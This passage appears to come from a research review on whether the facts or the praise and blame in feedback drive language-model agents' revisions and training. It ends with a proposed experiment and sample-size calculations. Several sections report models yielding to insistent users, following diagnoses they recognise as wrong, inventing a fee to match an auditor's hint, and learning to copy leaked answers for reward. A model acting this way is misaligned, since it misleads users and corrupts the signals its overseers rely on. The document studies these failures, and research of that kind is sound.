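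The finding that praise and blame had nearly equal effects therefore covers only seven fairly small models and one metric. It is evidence against a large, general benefit from either tone in translation, but it does not show what effect tone has when a critique is known to be right or wrong.

### Right and wrong diagnoses

Early experiments on correctness compared critiques of different quality. In *CriticEval* (2024), InternLM2-20B-Chat revised answers using critiques from Llama2-70B-Chat, itself, and humans. On tasks with objectively right answers, Llama2-70B-Chat's critiques scored 2.24 for quality and led to a correction score of 7.15. InternLM2's own critiques scored 7.53 and led to 10.33, and human critiques scored 8.00 and led to 50.50.

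Better critiques led to better corrections, but the gains were very uneven. A rise of over five points in critique quality added about three points to the correction score, and a further half-point rise added 40. The human critiques probably differed in some way that the quality score didn't measure, such as how much of the solution they revealed.

A good critique doesn't guarantee a good revision. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models don't fully incorporate external feedback. It ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the cause. So a success rate below 100% after correct critiques doesn't show that the agent distrusts the reviewer.

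Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying correctness alone in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*. They gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 538 faulty Python programs from an existing collection. Each program came with a correct human diagnosis, a plausible diagnosis that confidently pointed to the wrong place, or none, so the model had to find the fault itself.

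Correct diagnoses led to the most repairs for every model. For the three open-weight models, incorrect diagnoses led to fewer repairs than having no outside diagnosis. These models were more like the invented agent that trusts every critique than like the one that checks. GPT-5.3 Codex was best at resisting the incorrect diagnoses.

Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models separately whether each incorrect diagnosis identified the real fault, and the models overwhelmingly answered that it didn't. The same models still made more errors when they had to repair a program given that diagnosis. The researchers conclude that models can recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway.

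An agent using the critique as evidence would have no reason to do this. However, the paper describes the recognition test only for incorrect diagnoses, so a model that tended to reject any diagnosis would also do well on it. The question may also have prompted the models to check the diagnosis, which they didn't do while repairing code. The diagnosis was also given as an instruction, so a model might have carried it out because users usually want their instructions followed.

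Jaiswal and colleagues then took programs that a wrong diagnosis had already made worse and ran up to five more rounds of repair. In each round, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new incorrect diagnosis of the current program, which the repairing model saw alongside a failing test. The models were no more likely to overcome the incorrect diagnosis in the fifth round than in the first, even as the failures accumulated.

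Most of the damaged programs stayed broken when the models later tried to repair them without outside advice. The paper attributes this to the damaged starting point. But the researchers had selected these problems because the models had handled them badly, whereas the comparison problems were ones the models had failed to solve unaided. Some of the difference in recovery could therefore come from how the problems were chosen.

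### Wrong claims from insistent users

Other studies vary how forcefully a wrong claim is stated. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models all the evidence they needed to answer a question, together with a wrong answer. When the wrong answer came from a confident assistant, the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, fell by 16.1 percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, it fell by 32.9 points. The speaker changed along with the wording, so the extra drop could reflect deference to users in general as well as a response to insistence.

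Models that lost accuracy when a user made a wrong claim did not always adopt the claim. Another model, gpt-oss, answered 468 questions correctly without the wrong claim. When a user insisted on the claim, the model no longer answered 67 of these correctly. It adopted the user's answer in 19 cases, declined to answer in 34, and gave another wrong answer or no single answer in the rest. A study that counted only agreement with the user would have missed 48 of the 67 lost answers.

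Experiments that use only wrong claims also can't distinguish an agent that yields to pressure from one that readily reconsiders everything. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and others, challenges both right and wrong answers. As *FIGS* (2026) explains, SycEval's challenges start with a plain contradiction, then add a claim of expertise, a justification and finally an invented citation, so the later challenges contain apparent evidence as well as pressure.

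*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found two further problems in SycEval. First, its two kinds of challenge differed both in when the objection arrived and in whether they named an alternative answer, and naming one gives the model new content to consider or copy. Second, moving an instruction from the challenge to the original question reversed the direction of the difference in measured effect between two models.

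Whether a challenge does harm overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Using the earlier notation, with a for initial accuracy, f for the share of wrong answers fixed and b for the share of right answers broken, a challenge helps if

(1 − a) · f > a · b.

If a model starts with 80% accuracy, challenging its answers raises accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it breaks right ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends checking this break-even condition before calling a challenge harmful. In its experiments, models without enough room in their replies to finish reasoning seemed to have a single general tendency to switch answers, and suppressing harmful switches also suppressed useful ones. With enough room, models corrected wrong answers more than they abandoned right ones under pressure. The limit on reply length can therefore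 determine whether an agent appears to follow evidence or pressure.

A user's attitude can matter even before any challenge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) built 210 combinations of topic, trigger, stakes and the user's openness to disagreement. Openness predicted the severity of sycophancy better than any of the other three factors, and models were generally less likely to agree inappropriately with more receptive users. Hostility to disagreement is not evidence that the user is right, so this pattern fits approval-seeking better than weighing evidence, though it also fits a learned habit of placating hostile people.

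### How close researchers have come to the full design

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fully crosses the correctness of a critique with praise and blame. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) crosses correctness with authority. In one experiment, some of a model's simulated peers are labeled as authorities and endorse either the right answer or a wrong one, while the ordinary peers take the opposite side. The models were easier to mislead than to correct. But an authority label is a claim about reliability, so an agent using feedback as evidence should take it into account. Blame such as "careless work" is much less informative about whether the reviewer is right.

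*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) came closer by varying tone and recording whether the model's first answer was right. The models judged claims about cause and effect. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the answers, criticised their reasoning, and the software put either a polite, collaborative preamble or a stern, commanding one before the same critique. The table covers 226 cases for each of five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

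| Preamble | Right answers kept | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 418 | 100 | 154 | 458 |
| Stern | 369 | 149 | 188 | 424 |

The stern preamble raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 19.3% to 28.8%, and the share of wrong answers they corrected from 25.2% to 30.7%. These effects largely offset each other, as with the fourth invented agent, so final accuracy was nearly the same, at 50.6% after polite critiques and 49.3% after stern ones.

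The effect of tone varied considerably between models. Sternness made GPT-3.5 abandon more right answers without correcting any more wrong ones, but it hardly affected GPT-4o. All five models are old by the standards of 2026. The scores also depended heavily on which model judged the answers. When Chang and Geng replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge of the same answers, the net effect of criticism on Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed from 30 more right answers to 11 fewer. They used only GPT-4o's judgements to compare the tones.

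The auditor's critique could correctly reject a wrong answer and still misdiagnose the error, which evidently happened often. Only a third of the cases it attributed to selection bias actually involved it. The comparison of tones doesn't sort the results by whether the auditor named the right error, which would have brought the experiment much closer to the full design.

Chang and Geng found the opposite pattern in school mathematics, where the models had also received a wrong hint. Models abandoned 88 right answers after polite audits but only 32 after stern ones, and made a similar number of corrections after each. Chang and Geng infer that firmness helps in subjects with clear rules.

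The content of the audits could also explain the results. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that a fee was missing, and the model invented a fee to reach that figure. In another case, the stern auditor pointed out that Llama's working gave 45 while its conclusion was 50. The polite message was misleading and the stern one was correct, so comparing them can't show whether tone or correctness made the difference.

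## When verbal feedback changes a model's weights, which part does the work?

A critique, whether polite or stern, can also serve as training data. How much of it affects the weights depends on how the training method turns words into an update.

### Two ways to turn a comment into an update

Suppose the faulty `total` function contains the line `for i in range(len(xs) - 1)`, and a reviewer comments, "Bad work, the loop skips the last item."

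One method reduces the comment to a score and applies it to the whole response. GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward relative to the average for that problem. So the update discourages the function's name and correct final line as much as the faulty `- 1`.

The other method is self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has more information. The copy, or teacher, reads the comment and then goes through the original response, estimating at each position how likely it would now be to write each possible token. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, define the advantage of token v at position t as

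A_t(v) = log [π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t)],

where x is the task, f the feedback and y_<t the response up to that point. If the model originally gave `- 1` a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, its advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. A token to which both give the same probability has an advantage of zero. In a real example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range.

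Self-distillation has no loss term for approval, so feedback such as "Bad work" affects the weights only if it changes the teacher's output. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that such methods don't optimise the reward directly.

This also makes them vulnerable to bad advice. If a reviewer wrongly says the total should start from 1 and the teacher follows that advice, training will teach the mistake, whereas a reward based on sound tests would discourage it. The open-weight models that followed wrong diagnoses in Jaiswal and colleagues' experiments might make poor teachers for this reason.

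### Scores and hints from the same reply

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on users' replies to its answers. A reward model reads each answer with the user's reply and extracts up to two signals. The evaluative signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1. The directive signal is a short hint about what the answer should have done, which the reward model writes only if the reply contains a useful correction. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" produces both.

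The training objective adds the two together:

L = w_RL · L_GRPO + w_OPD · L_OPD.

L_GRPO applies the score to the whole response, and L_OPD moves the model's token probabilities towards those of a teacher that has read the hint. Both losses have a weight of 1 by default.

In the main test, a language model played three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases like "well done!" The table gives the average number of sessions before the assistant's first answer suited the user three times in a row, when one model learned from all three users.

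| User | Scores and hints | Scores only | Hints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| Average | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 |

Scores alone improved the assistant far more than hints alone, but it learned fastest with both. Wang and colleagues explain that hints carry more information but are available less often, because many replies contain no correction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one hint is less useful than one score. Training only on replies that produced both signals would have been a fairer comparison.

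How much the hints helped also depended on technical choices. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the combined method took 12.5 sessions when the software picked, from several candidates, the hint that best fitted the model's own likely wording. With randomly picked hints it took 16.1, slightly more than the 15.8 for scores alone. With the smaller model, teaching over the two most likely tokens at each position instead of the top four raised the average from 10.3 sessions to 20.2. An experimenter who tried only one of these weaker versions would have concluded that corrections add nothing to scores.

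*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides real shopping logs in a similar way, using purchases as reward and giving customers' later remarks to a teacher as text. When a customer rejects a product without saying why, a language model writes a likely reason, and the teacher receives that too. The weight updates can therefore depend on a reason the customer never gave, which may be wrong.

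### Test output and successful attempts

Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on 131 competitive programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation.

Unlike GRPO, self-distillation uses the text of the feedback and gives each token its own advantage. To find out how much the text alone contributed, the researchers averaged the token advantages into one number for each response. This version still beat GRPO but did less well than the full method. A comment can therefore improve training even as a single number, if that number reflects what the comment said as well as whether the attempt passed.

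They also varied what the teacher read.

| What the teacher read | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Test output and a successful attempt | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

Test output alone did about as well as GRPO, although the two figures come from slightly different points in training. The successful attempt was more useful, but the software needed only the pass/fail verdict to find it. On science questions and tool-use tasks, where no other feedback was available, Hübotter and colleagues showed the teacher successful attempts. Their method averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on the biology questions. Part of the advantage of "rich" feedback in the programming test may therefore come from using verdicts better.

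Test output can still help when every attempt at a problem fails. The verdicts then give every attempt the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are zero and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that problem. By default, the teacher receives test output only when there is no successful attempt to show it. If the experiment in the table followed this default, the 5.7 points gained by adding test output to successful attempts came from problems that gave GRPO no training signal.

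Showing the teacher the attempt made training less effective. Before training, a teacher that had seen the attempt wrote a new program with the same test output as the attempt in 30.0% of cases, compared with 10.1% for a teacher that had not seen it. As in the experiments on prompts, seeing an old attempt seems to encourage the model to repeat it.

The programming comparison has a flaw, because the feedback came from a random half of the tests that determined the final score. GRPO's rewards also came from those tests, but only the self-distillation teacher received details such as the input that caused a crash. Some of self-distillation's advantage could come from fitting programs to those cases. Gehring and colleagues guarded against this with private tests.

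The model also has to understand the feedback. Self-distillation did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Mixing the two methods improved the smallest Qwen3 model but made the 8-billion-parameter one slightly worse, so the benefit *OpenClaw-RL* found from combining scores with text may not generalize.

### Critiques compared with "correct" and "incorrect"

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critique adds anything to a verdict during training. Their learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. In their version of self-distillation, the learner answers a question, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. The algorithm then trains it to produce the revised answer from the question alone.

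Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If revisions were compared with one another instead, the model would often learn nothing. When critiques are good enough that 95% of revisions succeed, all eight revisions in a group will succeed 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and every advantage in those groups would be zero. With the first answers as the baseline, if only 30% of them were right, a successful revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the model keeps learning.

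They also tried training the learner to predict the critique itself, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the trained models answered on the first try, without feedback. The last row uses a scale from 1 to 10, and the other rows give the share of correct answers.

| Task | Untrained | Scores only | Scores, with critiques in the prompt | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
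|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO problems | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In the fourth column, the model read critiques and revised its answers during training, but only scores determined the weight updates. Its first answers were no better than those of a model that never saw a critique, except on Binary Matrix. A model can therefore learn to revise well with a critic's help without learning to answer well on its own.

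In the most relevant comparison, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. The model still made two attempts and trained on its revisions. On logic puzzles and mathematics, self-distillation worked considerably worse with only the verdict, so the verdict and the extra attempt cannot explain the whole gain. But the critic was about 30 times the learner's size, and its critiques may have included parts of solutions that the learner could not have found.

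The success of predicting critiques is more surprising, because this method never shows the model how to correct an answer. Its extra loss is

−log p(c | x, y),

where c is the critique of answer y to question x. Song and colleagues argue that scores teach little when success is rare. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, as on Binary Matrix before training, needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to get one informative reward, while every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict.

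An agent that can predict critiques has a model of its evaluator, which is useful whether the agent uses feedback as evidence or as reward.

### A reflection replaced by "try again"

In Shi, Chen and colleagues' *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes its own critique. After attempting a task, it gets a reward and a short text describing the outcome. If it fails, it writes a reflection and tries again. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection, which is assigned the second attempt's reward. The model also trains on successful second attempts with the reflection removed from the prompt, so that it can later succeed without one. A memory stores useful reflections for other tasks.

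Two of the tasks were grid puzzles. In FrozenLake the model had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it had to push a box onto a target. The model wasn't told the rules, and letters such as A and B stood for the objects. In the other task, HotpotQA, the model had to answer questions that required searching Wikipedia.

The researchers tested the effect of the reflection by replacing it with the record of the first attempt and a generic instruction to improve. The table gives the average reward after training, where 1 is perfect.

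| Model and task | Rewards only | Full method | No memory | Generic retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

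The generic retry did worse than the full method in all six cases, but its effect varied widely. For Qwen on Sokoban, it achieved about two-thirds of the full method's improvement over rewards alone. On FrozenLake, the same model did much worse with generic retries than with no retries.

The version without memory is a better comparison for measuring the effect of reflections, because a model that writes no reflections has none to store. In this comparison, reflections added 0.26 on FrozenLake and 0.28 on Sokoban for Qwen, but only 0.01 on HotpotQA for Olmo. Small differences mean little because each puzzle test had only 100 puzzles.

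The large differences are probably real, but they don't isolate the effect of the reflection's content. In the full method, the prompt for the second attempt contains the task and the reflection but not the first attempt. The generic version puts the failed attempt back into the prompt, where the model may copy it. It also removes the step in which the model works out what went wrong, along with the training that improves its reflections. The failed attempt's record did include outcomes such as "The agent fell into the hole", so the model with generic retries had the facts about its failure. It lacked an analysis of them, or perhaps just a prompt free of its old mistakes.

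### When the content is the answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, found a more basic flaw in feedback about the problem a model is training on. When they showed a model the correct answer to each training problem while it practised, its accuracy on those problems rose sharply, but it did no better on test problems than a model trained with GRPO alone.

The reward strengthens whatever leads to a correct final answer, including copying the answer from the prompt. Test problems don't come with an answer to copy. In the Critique-GRPO experiments, models that were shown the true answer rarely took advantage of it. Here, the model could have learned to, because copying earned reward.

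A gain from "content" is hard to interpret because a critique can identify a fault, explain a method or reveal the answer. All three count as informational content and can make the next attempt succeed, but a revealed answer teaches little about other problems. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems unaided, 40% of critiques reveal the answer, and the rest are useless. If the model copies every revealed answer, its success rate after feedback will be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%. A researcher who looked only at revised answers would see a gain of 28 percentage points and might conclude that the model had learned from its mistakes.

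In mathematics, Song and colleagues tested the model on new problems without feedback, so it had no critique to copy from during the test. Their form of self-distillation also removes the critique before training on the revision, so the model can't learn a habit of copying from critiques. It could still memorise answers to the training problems or learn from a solution that the critic supplied. The advantage of critiques over bare verdicts may therefore come partly from seeing a stronger model's work.

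Telling the critic not to reveal the answer may not prevent it from doing so. In one extension of *OpenClaw-RL*, the reward model could see the correct answer and had instructions not to reveal the solution in its hints. GPT-5 had a similar instruction when giving feedback to biology students in a study by Furuhashi and colleagues, but it sometimes hinted at the answer.

Shi and colleagues found a related problem when they let the model reflect on successful attempts as well as failures. The model sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current puzzle but were useless on others. They restricted reflection to failed attempts, which also made training more stable.

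Li and colleagues avoided leaks by having the model criticise its earlier attempts without being told whether they were right. The reward then determined only which of the resulting answers to strengthen. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 44.3% accuracy, compared with 42.8% using GRPO, and a 14-billion-parameter one averaged 64.0%, compared with 62.3%. Leaked answers can't explain these modest gains.

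Using feedback from other problems also avoids leaks, but Li and colleagues found that the model often answered directly without using it. A correct answer earned the same reward either way, so training did not encourage the model to use the feedback. If training on another problem's feedback brings no benefit, that may be because the model has learned not to use feedback of any kind.

### Whether training creates a desire for approval

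These experiments measured how well a model performed its task or how quickly it satisfied a user. A model that had come to value approval could do well on either measure. In *OpenClaw-RL*, the only goal was to match the users' tastes, so serving users and seeking their approval led to the same answers.

The training method doesn't settle the question either. Training on scores doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues scores. Self-distillation never scores the response for approval, but it could still pass on approval-seeking because the teacher is a copy of the model. If the teacher model takes the hint "be warmer" as a clue to what the user will praise, it will favour warmer words to win praise, and the student model will learn to write them. A teacher model that believed warm comments help pupils learn would pass on much the same words.

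Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these possibilities, because it gives a model conflicting beliefs about what its grader and its user want. They showed with gpt-oss-120b that training can make a model follow its grader more closely, but they didn't compare scores with critiques.

An experimenter could make that comparison by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with scores and the other with critiques, and then giving both the same conflicting beliefs. The copies would need to be about equally good at the tasks, because a more capable model might follow the grader more closely just by being better at working out what the grader wants.

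## What would a sound experiment look like?

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much of a coding agent's improvement comes from the facts in a message and how much from the praise or blame. If she keeps the agent's weights fixed, she can try every message on the same saved attempt. Comparing critiques with scores in training takes a separate training run for each kind of feedback.

### Seven messages after the same failure

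The experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenter collects programming problems with private tests that the agent never sees.
2. The agent writes one program for each problem, and the software saves the conversation.
3. For each program that fails, a reviewer who has not seen the solution runs it and writes one sentence locating the fault. Another reviewer confirms the diagnosis.
4. The software continues each saved conversation in seven ways, called arms.
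5. The agent submits exactly one more program, and the private tests mark it.

For the faulty `total` function, the agent would read the following.

| Arm | What the agent reads before its second attempt |
|---|---|
| No feedback | The task alone, without the first program |
| Retry prompt | "Every program gets a second attempt. Please submit yours." |
| Verdict | "Review finished: it fails." |
| Facts only | "Review finished: it fails. The loop stops before the last item." |
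| Facts with praise | "Great effort, but it fails. The loop stops before the last item." |
| Facts with blame | "Careless work, and it fails. The loop stops before the last item." |
| Swapped facts | "Review finished: it fails. February always has 28 days." |

"Facts only" means facts worded without praise or blame. The message still states the verdict, because the agent could otherwise infer it from the facts, and a comparison with the verdict arm would then mix the effects of the facts and the verdict.

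The main outcome is whether the second program passes the private tests. It also helps to record whether the agent changed the faulty line and how much of the rest it rewrote. The experimenter also sends the retry prompt after programs that already pass. This makes the prompt's statement true and lets the experimenter measure how often a second attempt breaks working code.

Subtracting one arm's success rate from another's gives these estimates.

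| Contrast | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Retry prompt − no feedback | The effect of revising the old program instead of starting afresh |
| Verdict − retry prompt | The effect of knowing that the program failed |
| Facts only − verdict | What the facts add to the verdict |
| Verdict − swapped facts | The harm done by irrelevant facts |
| Facts with praise − facts only | The effect of praise |
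| Facts with blame − facts only | The effect of blame |

Subtracting swapped facts from facts only would overstate what the facts add if the swapped ones do harm.

### Confounds and remedies

| Confound | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Text length | Pad short messages with sentences from the task description until all are equally long |
| Number of attempts | Allow one further attempt in every arm |
| Stopping rule | Mark the last program, and never let a test result end a run early, as it did in *RLEF* |
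| History in the prompt | Show the same failed program in every arm except no feedback, and repeat some arms without it |
| Leaked answers | Keep the solution from the reviewer, and test whether the facts help without the old program |
| Severity changed by rewriting | Leave the factual sentence untouched and put the praise or blame in front of it |
| Verdict inferred from the facts | State the verdict in every arm that contains facts |

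Length is hard to separate from content because facts take up space. Liu and colleagues found that brief comments worked better than detailed ones, but they had no brief and detailed versions of equal length to compare. Among messages with the same level of detail, length had almost no relation to quality, so length alone is an unlikely explanation. Padding shorter messages to equal length would test this directly, but the padding could distract the agent. Running a sample of the messages without padding would show whether it does.

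Showing the agent the old program can also hide an effect of the message, because an agent that copies heavily may ignore the message. When Gumaan had small models always choose the likeliest next token, they exactly reproduced a failed action in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, and never produced it beforehand. Copying can't by itself create a difference between arms that all show the same program, but the experimenter should repeat the verdict and facts-only arms without the program to check whether copying hid one.

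To check whether the facts leak the solution, the experimenter can give them and the task to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't seen the failed program. A fact like "The loop stops before the last item" should help little with writing `total` from scratch. If the copy solves many more problems with the facts than with the task alone, the facts probably contain part of the solution. In Yen and colleagues' study, feedback from the critic that had read the grading rubric would probably fail this check.

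### Changing the tone and nothing else

A language model can reword a neutral critique as praise or blame, but it may also change other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, reduced this problem by rewording twice. They studied reward models, which score other models' answers. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, they could take a positive answer, reword it to be negative, and then reword the result to be positive again. Comparing the two reworded versions cancels out side effects common to both, such as corrected typos.

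The method assumes that changing the tone has the same side effects in either direction. Severity drift breaks this assumption because it occurred mainly when Liu and colleagues' rewriter made the tone negative. It is therefore safer to leave the factual sentence unchanged and add a phrase such as "Careless work".

An experiment needs more than one phrase of praise and one of blame. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that experimenters want to know the effect of a feature within a text but can usually randomise only whole texts. If "careless" makes the agent look for typing errors, the agent is responding to that word rather than to blame in general. Drawing at random from, say, 20 phrases of praise and 20 of blame limits the influence of any one phrase.

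The agent may still infer from blame that the fault is serious. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined the same problem in surveys, where calling a country a democracy also changes people's beliefs about where it is. They tested three remedies:

- Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help.
- Specifying other details of the scenario balanced people's beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others.
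- Describing a scenario in which chance had determined the attribute tended to balance all the background beliefs, but raised other issues.

For the coding agent, the experimenter could state the severity in every message ("This one fault causes every failure") and tell the agent that a coin toss chose the opening phrase. Running each tone condition with and without the coin-toss statement would help estimate how much of any tone effect comes from the agent's inferences about the reviewer.

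### Checking the facts and the tone

Before the main runs, raters who don't know the purpose of the study read the messages in random order. They write down the fault each message describes, its severity and any suggested fix. Someone who can't see which version each answer came from then compares the answers.

This check needs a large sample. For negative wording, Liu and colleagues found 7 of 12 critiques preserved, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 85%. If raters find no changes in 300 messages, the true rate is probably below 1%.

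The experimenter also has to check that the agent notices the tone, for example by asking it how pleased the reviewer seemed. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* warns that such questions can change how participants think and behave, and suggests that it is often better to ask them in a pilot study. With a language model, the experimenter can ask the question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

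The copy should also answer questions about things the tone was not supposed to change, such as the location and severity of the fault. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* describes this kind of check for a video intended to make people anxious, where the experimenter verifies that the video changed their anxiety and not other psychological attributes.

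### How many runs

Suppose the agent repairs 55% of programs after a verdict and 60% after the facts. For independent runs, a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reduces to

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²,

where n is the number of runs per arm, p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and δ is the difference between them. Testing at the 5% level makes z_α/2 equal to 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) makes z_β equal to 0.84. Then

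n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

Seven arms would need about 10,700 runs. They also allow 21 pairwise comparisons, some of which could look significant by chance, so the experimenter should choose the main comparisons in advance and adjust the significance level for the number chosen.

To test whether tone changes how closely the agent follows right and wrong facts, the experimenter would need to measure an interaction, as in the two-by-two design. The experimenter would add swapped facts with praise and with blame, then compare the effect of swapping the facts under praise with its effect under blame. This estimate includes noise from four cells instead of two, so detecting a five-point interaction takes about 3,060 runs per cell, or 12,240 in total.

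Interactions may also be smaller than the effects they modify. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives that figure for an interaction half the size of the main effect. Here, detecting an interaction of 2.5 points would take about 49,000 runs. A common mistake is to keep the original sample size per cell. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a study with 80% power to detect a simple effect would then have only 51% power to detect an interaction in which another factor eliminates that effect.

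### Pairing and repeated runs

Running every problem in every arm reduces the number of runs needed, because each problem's difficulty then affects all arms alike. The experimenter analyses the difference between arms on each problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that, for pairs of models, the variance of this difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Without pairing, it is about 2p(1 − p). If the same holds for two arms of one model, about 770 problems with one run per arm would be enough, and fewer if the arms behave more alike than two different models do.

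Running each problem several times can reduce the number of problems further. Miller's full formula is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Now n is the number of problems, and K_A and K_B are the runs per problem in arms A and B. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much results vary between runs on one problem, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the arms varies from problem to problem. Suppose both σ² terms are 0.12 and ω² is 0.02, so the benefit of the facts on a problem typically differs from its average by about 14 points.

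| Runs per problem in each arm | Problems needed | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 820 |
| 5 | 214 | 1,070 |
| 20 | 101 | 2,020 |
| Unlimited | 63 | Unlimited |

Repeating runs on the same problems is useful when problems are scarce, but otherwise adding new problems gives the same precision with fewer runs. A pilot study can estimate how much results vary between problems and between runs of the same problem, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains how to separate the two.

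Repeated runs on one problem are not independent, because they share whatever makes the facts more or less useful for that problem. With 10 problems and 153 runs of each, or 1,530 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points under the assumptions above. Treating the runs as independent would give 1.8 points, and a five-point difference would look convincing even though it is barely larger than the correct standard error. In a worked example in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), three repeats on each of five tasks gave only five paired observations, and the test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance.

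Related problems, such as several from one software project, raise the same difficulty. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity within groups. On a reading test with several questions per passage, clustered standard errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones.

How much the choice of problems matters depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. It introduces *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on using regression models to estimate question difficulty and sources of variation.

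*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These figures reflect variation between runs of the same benchmark, so they suit claims about accuracy on that benchmark better than claims about new problems.

The experimenter can test the analysis by running the facts-only arm twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) showed why such a test matters. They compared single scores from identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons.

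Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is), because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### Showing that tone makes no difference

Suppose the agent's success rate is one percentage point higher after blame than after praise, and the difference isn't significant. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, because the study may have been too small to detect it.

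An equivalence test starts with the smallest effect that would matter, say three points in either direction. One test checks whether the true effect is above −3, and another whether it is below +3. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

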